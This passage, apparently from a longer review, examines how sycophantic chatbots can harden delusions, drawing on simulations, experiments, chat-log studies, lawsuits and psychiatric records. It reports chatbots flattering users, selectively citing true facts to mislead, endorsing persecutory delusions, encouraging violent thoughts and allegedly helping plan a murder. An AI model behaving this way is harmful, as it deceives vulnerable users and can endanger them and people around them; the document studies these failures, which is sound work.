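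She would be right to double the odds only if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree when someone is following her as when nobody is. If it would have agreed whatever the truth, its replies carry no information and she should still be at 10%. If it agreed with 95% of well-founded suspicions and 90% of unfounded ones, five agreeing replies should raise her estimate only from 10% to about 13%. One disagreeing reply should halve the odds, outweighing twelve agreeing ones.

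The same arithmetic applies to a forum. If five members reply that this is happening to them too, and she doubles the odds for each reply, she again arrives at 78%. But those five are on the forum because they believe in gang-stalking. If they would have agreed with her whether or not anyone was following her, her estimate should stay at 10%.

If five people had each watched her street on a different day, they would be separate sources, and their agreement would count five times. Five replies in one chat come from a single model, which generates each reply with its earlier ones as input. Even if the first reply justified a doubling, the other four would add almost nothing, so her estimate should stop at about 18%.

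### A simulated user and a flattering bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this arithmetic and ran it on a computer. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

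1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most support the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
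4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by how much likelier the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

In the basic version, the user assumes the bot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a "catastrophic" delusional spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. That takes twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones, because 1.5¹² is about 130. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π between 0 and 1.

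An impartial bot very rarely led the user that far astray, and with these numbers the chance is under 1% however long the conversation lasts. The rate rose with every increase in sycophancy and was reliably above the impartial level even when the bot flattered the user in only one round in ten. When the bot always flattered, half of the users ended up sure of the false claim and half sure of the true one, depending on which they happened to voice at the start. The bot supports whatever the user said last, without aiming to persuade anyone of either claim. The user then becomes surer and says it more often, and the bot supports it again.

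To check whether the flattery mattered and not just the false information, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said. This bot also caused spirals, but fewer at every level.

Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. That is probably too high for this purpose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the Fanous study recorded sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The simulated user also learns only through the bot, never from friends, newspapers or their own observation. This is unrealistic for most people, though less so for someone who has stopped trusting their relatives and doctors.

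### Misleading with true statements

Chandra and colleagues tested whether it helps to stop the bot from making things up. Their version reported only real evidence but still picked whichever piece suited the user. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with the bot's sycophancy.

In the model, an impartial bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A flattering bot chooses between two facts. When the user has just voiced the false belief, it reports a misleading fact if it has one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user has voiced the true belief, it reports a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. If the user is 50% sure of the false belief, these rates average out to 40%, the same as for an impartial bot. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of it, most of what a constantly flattering bot reports is misleading,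 even though every fact is true. With ten facts to choose from instead of two, the bot could find a misleading one 99% of the time.

A chatbot talking to a targeted individual can cite plenty of facts that seem to support the person's belief, such as MKULTRA, the research on hearing microwaves and the real stalking victims whom police have dismissed. A reply that listed only these would pass any fact-check, but it would mislead because the reader would take it for a fair sample of what is known.

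### Whether a warning helps

The user in these simulations makes one serious mistake by assuming that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot works. This user has no idea at first how sycophantic the bot is, and has to work that out from its replies while also trying to settle the question.

The warning helped greatly. When the bot flattered most of the time, warned users noticed that its reports followed their own opinions and stopped relying on it, which left them uncertain but not deluded. Moderate flattery was more dangerous because the bot was useful often enough that users kept listening. The rate of spirals was reliably above the impartial level when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and fell when π was higher. The bot that told only the truth misled warned users more than the one that made things up, probably because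 selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

The paper's title mentions "ideal Bayesians", but the high rates occur among users with a false assumption about the bot. By the rules of probability, a correctly informed user who starts at even odds will reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that a small increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots. But their results support warnings more strongly than their conclusion suggests.

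Real people may not use a warning as well as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who notice that a chatbot is flattering them become sceptical, while others accept the flattery or even like it. The New York Times reported the delusional spirals of two men who had come to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on.

### A number puzzle with an agreeable partner

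Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on people. They recruited 557 adults online to play a well-known game in which the player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Most players guess something like "numbers that go up by two". The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

In each of three rounds, players stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Every sequence in the confirming, disconfirming and random versions obeyed the real rule, so the chatbot could mislead players only by its choice of examples.

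| Chatbot's instructions | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give sequences that fit the player's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Give sequences that break the player's guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Run the game, with no instruction about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 |
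| Praise the player's thinking, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | not reported |

The ordinary chatbot, which was not told to agree, performed much like the one told to confirm every guess. Players who used it became slightly more confident, and hardly any found the rule. Players who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find it.

Batista and Griffiths explain this with probability theory. Evidence is useful to a learner because it doesn't depend on what the learner thinks. If a chatbot instead produces examples based on the learner's guess, they will fit the guess however wrong it is. A learner who mistakes these examples for independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. This can happen even when the learner isn't vain or engaging in wishful thinking.

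With about 100 players in each group, 5.9% is about six people. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance, and the difference between the ordinary and disconfirming ones was barely significant on a one-sided test. The confidence results are much firmer, although more people dropped out before giving a final rating in the random group (16%) than in the confirming group (2%). The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. People also have little personal stake in being right about even numbers.

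The game does resemble one thing targeted individuals do. Someone who suspects that harassers use cars might ask a chatbot what else harassers do with cars, get a list, and then notice those things on the street. Each sighting fits the suspicion because the chatbot based its list on what the person already suspected.

### Agreement about politics, quarrels and money

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on opinions people already held. Participants briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot instructed to affirm or question their views, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The affirming chatbots made people's opinions more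 extreme and made people surer of them, and the questioning ones did the opposite.

The third experiment separated two things that an agreeable chatbot usually does together. Some chatbots offered facts on the participant's side, and others offered only approval. The facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, and the approval for most of the enjoyment. This result fits the simulations, where a careful choice of evidence was enough to mislead. It also suggests a chatbot with a cool, neutral tone could strengthen a belief as much as a gushing one. Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased, so they were unlikely to correct for the one-sided selection of facts.

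A chatbot's agreement can also affect personal relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict made participants less willing to repair it and, according to Batista and Griffiths, more certain that they had been in the right. Of all these results, this one is closest to the situation of someone whose sister has just told them that nobody is following them.

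The best evidence on the other side is an experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, out of 30 that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning, on average, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

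This effect was weaker when the chatbot was told to be even more agreeable, but people still ended up no further apart than with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. For example, someone who has thought of two reasons to buy shares and then hears five for and three against has learned three reasons not to buy.

They also point out a weakness in the earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which compared a sycophantic chatbot with a deliberately unsycophantic one. That comparison doesn't show how talking to an ordinary chatbot differs from talking to nobody. In Rathje's experiments, ordinary chatbots made no difference to political opinions, but those with special instructions did.

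The number puzzle and the money decisions both suggest that it matters whether a chatbot offers contrary evidence, although their results seem to conflict. The chatbot in the puzzle mostly supplied examples that fitted the player's guess, while the one in the money decisions also supplied some arguments against the participant's leaning. For a user who thinks a neighbour is coughing in code, whether the reply mentions hay fever at all may therefore matter more than how sympathetic the rest of it is. But sycophancy could be worse with extreme views. *AI Pandering*, a study of political conversations, found that chatbots moved towards the user's starting position in 60% to 90% of cases, and did so most with extreme personas.

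### How a chatbot picks up its user's words

A chatbot can use a user's own terms in its first reply, whereas a newcomer to a forum takes weeks to learn its vocabulary. The user's message is part of the model's context, and the model has learned from billions of pages that a reply usually calls a thing by the name the other person gave it. After "the noise campaign started again at six", the model is much more likely to write "noise campaign" than "the traffic". A reply that repeats the phrase presupposes that the campaign exists, even if the model has not assessed whether it does.

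Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations, including 5,000 in English. She chose common nouns that have synonyms, so the writer could have used another word. For each noun, she took how often one side used it right after the other side had, and subtracted how often that side used it in general. If ChatGPT used "pattern" in 20% of all its replies but in 64% of its replies to messages containing the word, the score would be 0.44.

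The average score was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. People talking to each other in two comparison sets scored between 0.103 and 0.132. ChatGPT was about three times as responsive to its users' nouns as they were to ChatGPT's. Blevins found a similar imbalance in all eight languages she studied, but no consistent sign that the imbalance grew as conversations went on.

Some of this is probably staying on the subject. A user who asks for an essay about bridges will get the word "bridge" back, and people ask ChatGPT for essays far more often than they ask their friends. The models were also GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. An earlier study, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), avoided the first problem by having 16 models fill in one speaker's part in existing human dialogues. The models often matched the other speaker's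 style more closely than the original human had. Training models to follow instructions reduced most kinds of matching but increased the repetition of proper nouns, which is the kind most relevant to a named campaign or device.

Models also add to what users tell them. Augustin and colleagues describe research on "semantic leakage", in which a word in the prompt brings loosely related ideas into the reply. When researchers gave GPT-4o the sentence "He likes yellow. He works as a…", it added "school bus driver". A message about perps could similarly make words like "surveillance" or "operation" more likely in the reply, but liking yellow is very different from fearing strangers, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

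Users picked up ChatGPT's nouns about as readily as people pick up each other's. So if a chatbot offers a name for what is happening to someone, that person may well start using it.

Repeating someone's words is sometimes appropriate. A chatbot that says "the coughing frightened you" shows that it has read the message, and a good therapist might say the same. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates this kind of emotional support from accepting the user's premises without challenge. It used another AI model's ratings to test whether long runs of either behaviour were related to the safety of a model's later replies. Accepting premises was the only behaviour whose link with safety differed between delusional conversations and ones in which the user was merely distressed. The paper calls the effect "narrative debt". Each turn in which the model goes along with the user's story makes it harder to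 stop later, when the user may be in danger.

Nobody has shown that hearing a chatbot repeat one's own terms hardens a belief in any of the three senses. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving two groups the same replies, one with the users' own terms and one without.

### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin have proposed that several of these tendencies work together in AI-associated delusions. They call the result an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. It combines sycophancy with two other tendencies:

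- Linguistic alignment is the copying of the user's words and sentence structure. It concerns form, and it can happen without any agreement.
- Hyperpersonalised generation is the production of new content out of the user's own ideas, history and earlier messages. It adds to a belief instead of only approving it.

Suppose a user writes that the noise campaign has followed them to a new flat. A reply is aligned if it repeats the phrase "noise campaign", personalised if it recalls the user's dispute with a former landlord and suggests that he passed on the address, and sycophantic if it says the user is right to be suspicious. A single sentence could do all three, and the next message would build on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* offers some support for this, since it found that chatbots in real conversations commonly rephrased and extrapolated what users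 had said.

The spiral is a hypothesis, and Augustin and colleagues say so repeatedly. Their paper is a narrative review, so they chose the literature by judgement and did not try to find all of it. They have separate evidence for each part of the spiral but none that the parts combine as they describe. They write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The proposal also describes a process and not who is at risk, so it doesn't explain why very few heavy users become deluded. For that, they cite risk factors listed by others, including lost sleep, drug use, isolation and a family history of psychosis.

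To test whether the combination matters, researchers could build eight chatbots, one for each combination of the three parts switched on or off, and see whether all three together change beliefs by more than the sum of their separate effects. Rathje and colleagues took a small step toward this by comparing facts with approval. Their comparison gives some reason to think that content is the most important part, although Augustin and colleagues suspect it is sycophancy.

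*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) tested for a feedback loop more directly, though only with simulated people. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation began with the user saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid message from the other.

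This shows that a chatbot can drift towards its user's suspicions. It is much weaker evidence of how a person would respond, because the "user" was the same model as the chatbot and had the same tendency to match whatever it reads. Two copies might escalate together where a person would have changed the subject. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

Nielsen and Osler accept that sycophancy can strengthen a belief but think that accounts like these focus too much on beliefs. Augustin and colleagues partly address this criticism by suggesting that feeling understood may lead a user to trust a chatbot, whatever it is validating. If so, an experiment that measures only how sure people are of their beliefs would miss part of the effect.

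### Explanations on request

A targeted individual who asks a forum how a cough, a white van and a late letter fit together has to wait for replies, while a chatbot answers in seconds. The question assumes that the events are connected, so the most likely text to follow it is an explanation of the connection. A model can also reply that the events are probably unrelated, but to do so it has to reject that assumption.

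Someone looking for connections between events will nearly always find one. Ten events make 45 pairs, and if any two unrelated events had a one-in-twenty chance of sharing some striking detail, such as a colour, a number or a time of day, the chance of at least one match would be about 90%. People get tired of looking for such matches, and their friends get tired sooner, but a chatbot can keep going. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to examine a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it purported to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend and intelligence agencies.

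The fluency of such an account is little evidence that it is true, because the same chatbot can usually produce a fluent account of the opposite. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot will probably say yes to a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to one who asks whether they are getting shorter. People find it hard to discount fluency. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made users more confident in a chatbot's answers even when they were no more accurate.

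*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on chatbots that argue for a conspiracy. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software judged about nine in ten of the theories false.

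| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One conversation with a chatbot that argued for a probably false theory made people noticeably surer of it, so this is hardening in the sense of stronger conviction. On average, chatbots that argued against a theory were not clearly more persuasive than those that argued for it, although they produced more of the very large changes in belief. In the first study, participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

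Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect while making few false claims. It stressed suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless. The truthful but flattering chatbot in Chandra's simulations works the same way, and these conversations show the effect on real people.

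Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, but the result shows that a capable chatbot need not build a case for whatever it is asked to support.

The chatbots in these studies were instructed to persuade, and no participant asked for help connecting events from their own life. A user who does ask gives a milder version of that instruction, though how often ordinary chatbots comply is a separate question. The participants were also undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100, so the results apply more to someone with a new suspicion than to someone who has been certain for years.

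The corrections that followed worked surprisingly well. In the first study, a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, and belief fell to about six points below its starting level. The students in the firefighter experiments were harder to correct, but they had heard only that their evidence was worthless, whereas Costello and colleagues' participants heard reasons to think the theory was wrong. Those participants also got the correction within minutes, from researchers they had no reason to fear. Someone who believes that the police, their doctor and their sister are all involved in the plot might take the same correction as another attempt to silence them.

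## Delusional conversations in chat logs, court cases and patient records

Other evidence comes from people who became deluded while using ordinary chatbots. Some have given researchers their conversations, some families have sued, and psychiatrists have recorded chatbot use in patients' notes. This evidence is more directly relevant than the experiments, but almost all of it concerns people who had already come to harm or fallen ill.

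### Nineteen people's conversations

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, anyone who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically could upload their conversations through an online survey. The researchers publicised the survey through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 people's logs contain delusions.

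The logs hold 391,562 messages. Two people account for nearly half, so the researchers calculated most rates per person and then averaged them. They looked through every log but could not label every message by hand, so they wrote 28 codes, such as "the user expresses social isolation", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted a message, given the three messages before it. They counted a code as present in a message if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

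To check Gemini's labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people rating each message. Kappa, the measure of agreement that Bell and colleagues used, was 0.566 between Gemini and the majority of the human raters, and 0.613 among the humans. Gemini agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was only moderate in both cases.

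Gemini mostly erred by applying codes too often. It applied a code 116 times when most human raters did not, and missed one only eight times. Among the 280 messages picked at random, Gemini applied the code to 49 and the human majority to 25. The percentages for the full logs are therefore probably too high, and some may be about double the true figure.

| Code | Share of messages | Labels confirmed by human raters |
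| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The paper's best-known result is that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, although one of its captions gives the share as more than 70%. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes reassuring a frightened user even if the reply doesn't agree that anyone is following them, so a kind therapist might also score highly. The study had no logs from untroubled heavy users for comparison, so it can't show whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic.

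A more informative figure is the share of chatbot replies that endorsed a delusion, which was 29.4%, nearly twice the share of users' messages that did so. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, which leaves more room for at least one endorsement, so the difference need not mean that users were following the chatbots' lead.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, and GPT-5 accounted for 11.8%. The results therefore mostly describe one old model with a reputation for sycophancy. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and endorsed delusions in these logs, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

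### Persecution in the logs

None of the 28 codes covers persecution, so the study doesn't count how often a chatbot confirmed someone's belief that they were being followed or spied on. However, an appendix briefly summarises each log. Three of the 19 people felt that they were being watched. One had also come to believe, while discussing science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. Another also thought that the chatbot was building a special AI system for them. The third also believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

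A fourth log, which the researchers did not count among these three, more closely resembles the way targeted individuals answer objections. The user had been discussing whether AI was sentient, and cited articles and the accounts of people they knew as evidence against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

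These examples suggest that persecutory beliefs can grow out of grandiose ones. Someone who thinks they have made a world-changing discovery has reason to expect powerful people to be interested. One chatbot presented surveillance as a kind of compliment, telling a user that they would be interviewed, monitored "a little" and heavily recruited. Many targeted individuals, by contrast, start by noticing ordinary coughs and cars, then look for a reason anyone would target them.

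Sixteen of the 19 people expressed isolation in more than four messages. In 17 logs, the chatbot claimed more than four times to have a connection with the user that other people lacked, although human raters confirmed only seven of the 11 labels they checked for this kind of claim. Such claims could weaken someone's ties to relatives in much the same way as a forum's advice to distrust them.

### Replies to violent thoughts

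Gemini flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about other people. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 82. Only two people wrote more than four of these messages, so the results may depend heavily on a few conversations.

According to the paper's introduction and one of its figures, chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases. They discouraged violence in 16.7%. The main text says they encouraged the thoughts in 17% of cases, which may be a mix-up with the percentage for discouragement.

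Even the correct figure would be uncertain, because human raters testing the labels confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence. If the same proportion held for replies to violent thoughts, chatbots would have encouraged them in about 10% of cases, not a third. The labels may be more reliable for replies to openly violent messages, but the researchers, who had checked the users' messages by hand, did not check every reply that way. The label for discouraging violence did equally badly in the test.

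One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, do it with her beside him.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In the best-known persecutory case, police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reports. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her death was ruled a homicide and his a suicide, according to The American Bazaar. The claims about ChatGPT's role are allegations made in two legal complaints.

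Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in December 2025. It was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court later that month. The table is based on excerpts and summaries of the complaints published in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case* and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

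| Process | What the complaints allege | Counterpart in gang-stalking communities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy and confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. | Members reassure a newcomer whom relatives and police have disbelieved. |
| Naming | ChatGPT recast the people closest to him as "adversaries, operatives, or programmed threats". | Members call strangers "perps". |
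| Explanation | ChatGPT told him that he had uncovered a global conspiracy to fake an alien invasion, and that people he knew were trying to kill him. | Members explain that doubting relatives have joined the campaign. |

The words in the "naming" row come from the lawyers' summary, which doesn't show who used them first. Chatbots often copy their users' nouns, so ChatGPT may have called Soelberg's mother an operative only after he did. If it used the word first, it gave him a new way to see her. The full conversations would show which happened.

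Grandeur and persecution appear together in the complaints, as they do in the chat logs. The Adams complaint alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him his love had given it a soul.

Other things in Soelberg's life may have contributed. The Independent mentions a history of mental health struggles, and the federal complaint describes a divorce in 2018 and alcohol abuse. The complaint calls him "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world it says ChatGPT created, but also claims that the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with the chatbot. Both could be true, since a person close to a crisis might not have one without a trigger. But even a complete record of the conversations would not show what Soelberg would have done without ChatGPT.

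OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because it overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. He also saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

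Before either suit, OpenAI had described its general response to such concerns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it make ChatGPT better at recognising distress. By its own measure, this reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the state suit by Adams's estate among them. The February order and the April ruling are procedural and do not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. A later verdict would settle legal responsibility in the estate's case, but it would not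 show how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

A more recent suit, summarised in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a woman in North Carolina, who believed that her husband was abusing her and meant to make her penniless by divorcing her. According to the suit, ChatGPT then helped her plan his murder. Such beliefs are hard to judge from one side of a conversation. Many people who say that their husband is abusive are right, and a chatbot that treated them all as deluded would fail people in danger. But helping to plan a murder is wrong whether or not the husband is abusive.

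Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. But lawsuits are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people sue over the gravest outcomes and need a lawyer who thinks they can win. News reports have a similar bias. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most commonly reported outcomes, and cautions that the accounts rely on what journalists and relatives believed.

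### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Psychiatric records depend less on who complains or sues. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 notes from 126 patients contained at least one of these terms.

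Two of the researchers judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with a harmful effect of chatbot use. Delusions were the most common harm, recorded in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The researchers did not describe individual cases, to protect patients' privacy, so readers cannot tell how many of the 11 felt persecuted. The researchers also counted delusions about a chatbot as harm, and a patient could have those even if the chatbot had never agreed with anything delusional.

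The notes described 32 patients using chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to learn about their illness, practise a kind of talking therapy or ease loneliness. We can't compare them with the 38 to judge whether chatbots help more patients than they harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and were probably more likely to write down something that worried them.

In *New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the study, Østergaard says that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions or paranoia. That goes further than the published paper, which states that clinical notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. His advice that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be careful with chatbots is still sensible, since caution has little downside for them and a worsening delusion can do serious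 harm.

### First episodes at a Tennessee hospital

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They read the notes of patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis and whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted 73 patients into three groups. In 28 cases, or 0.013% of everyone whose records were searched, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for harmless things such as finding recipes.

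Seventeen (61%) of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of those whose use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, and would fit the idea that confirmation has the most effect on someone who is still looking for an explanation.

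The difference could also have more ordinary causes. Patients in the first group were younger, with a median age of 27.5 against 36.5 for those with delusions about AI, and first episodes are most common in young adults. Clinicians also tend to ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears, so they may be more likely to learn about chatbot use then than when treating someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years.

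People who have a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusion. The raters based these judgements on clinicians' notes, without seeing the conversations, and no one has validated the classification.

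The notes on 24 of the 28 patients were written after the release of GPT-4o. This fits the model's reputation for sycophancy, but 57% of the search period came after its release. Chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing, so more cases would have appeared in later notes even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models.

Clinicians' recollections suggest that records miss some cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, published in January 2026. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that in one year she had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them, both of whom had messianic beliefs. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year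 whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of those seven may also be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so adding the two counts could count some patients twice.

### OpenAI's weekly estimate

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any hospital. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 560,000 people. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cautioned that its numbers were rough. Bergson and colleagues still cited the estimate a year later.

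OpenAI's 0.07% estimate counts users who show signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If people with schizophrenia used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, about 2.7 million weekly users would have it, nearly five times OpenAI's figure. Everyone in the 0.07% could therefore have been ill before they first used a chatbot, though ChatGPT could still have made many of them worse.

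Small detection errors matter a lot at such low rates. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one healthy user in 2,000, who might be a novelist writing about a conspiracy, those errors would make up 0.05% of all users, or most of the 0.07%. The method could also miss someone who fears persecution but shows no sign of an emergency, and calmly asks how to find a hidden camera.

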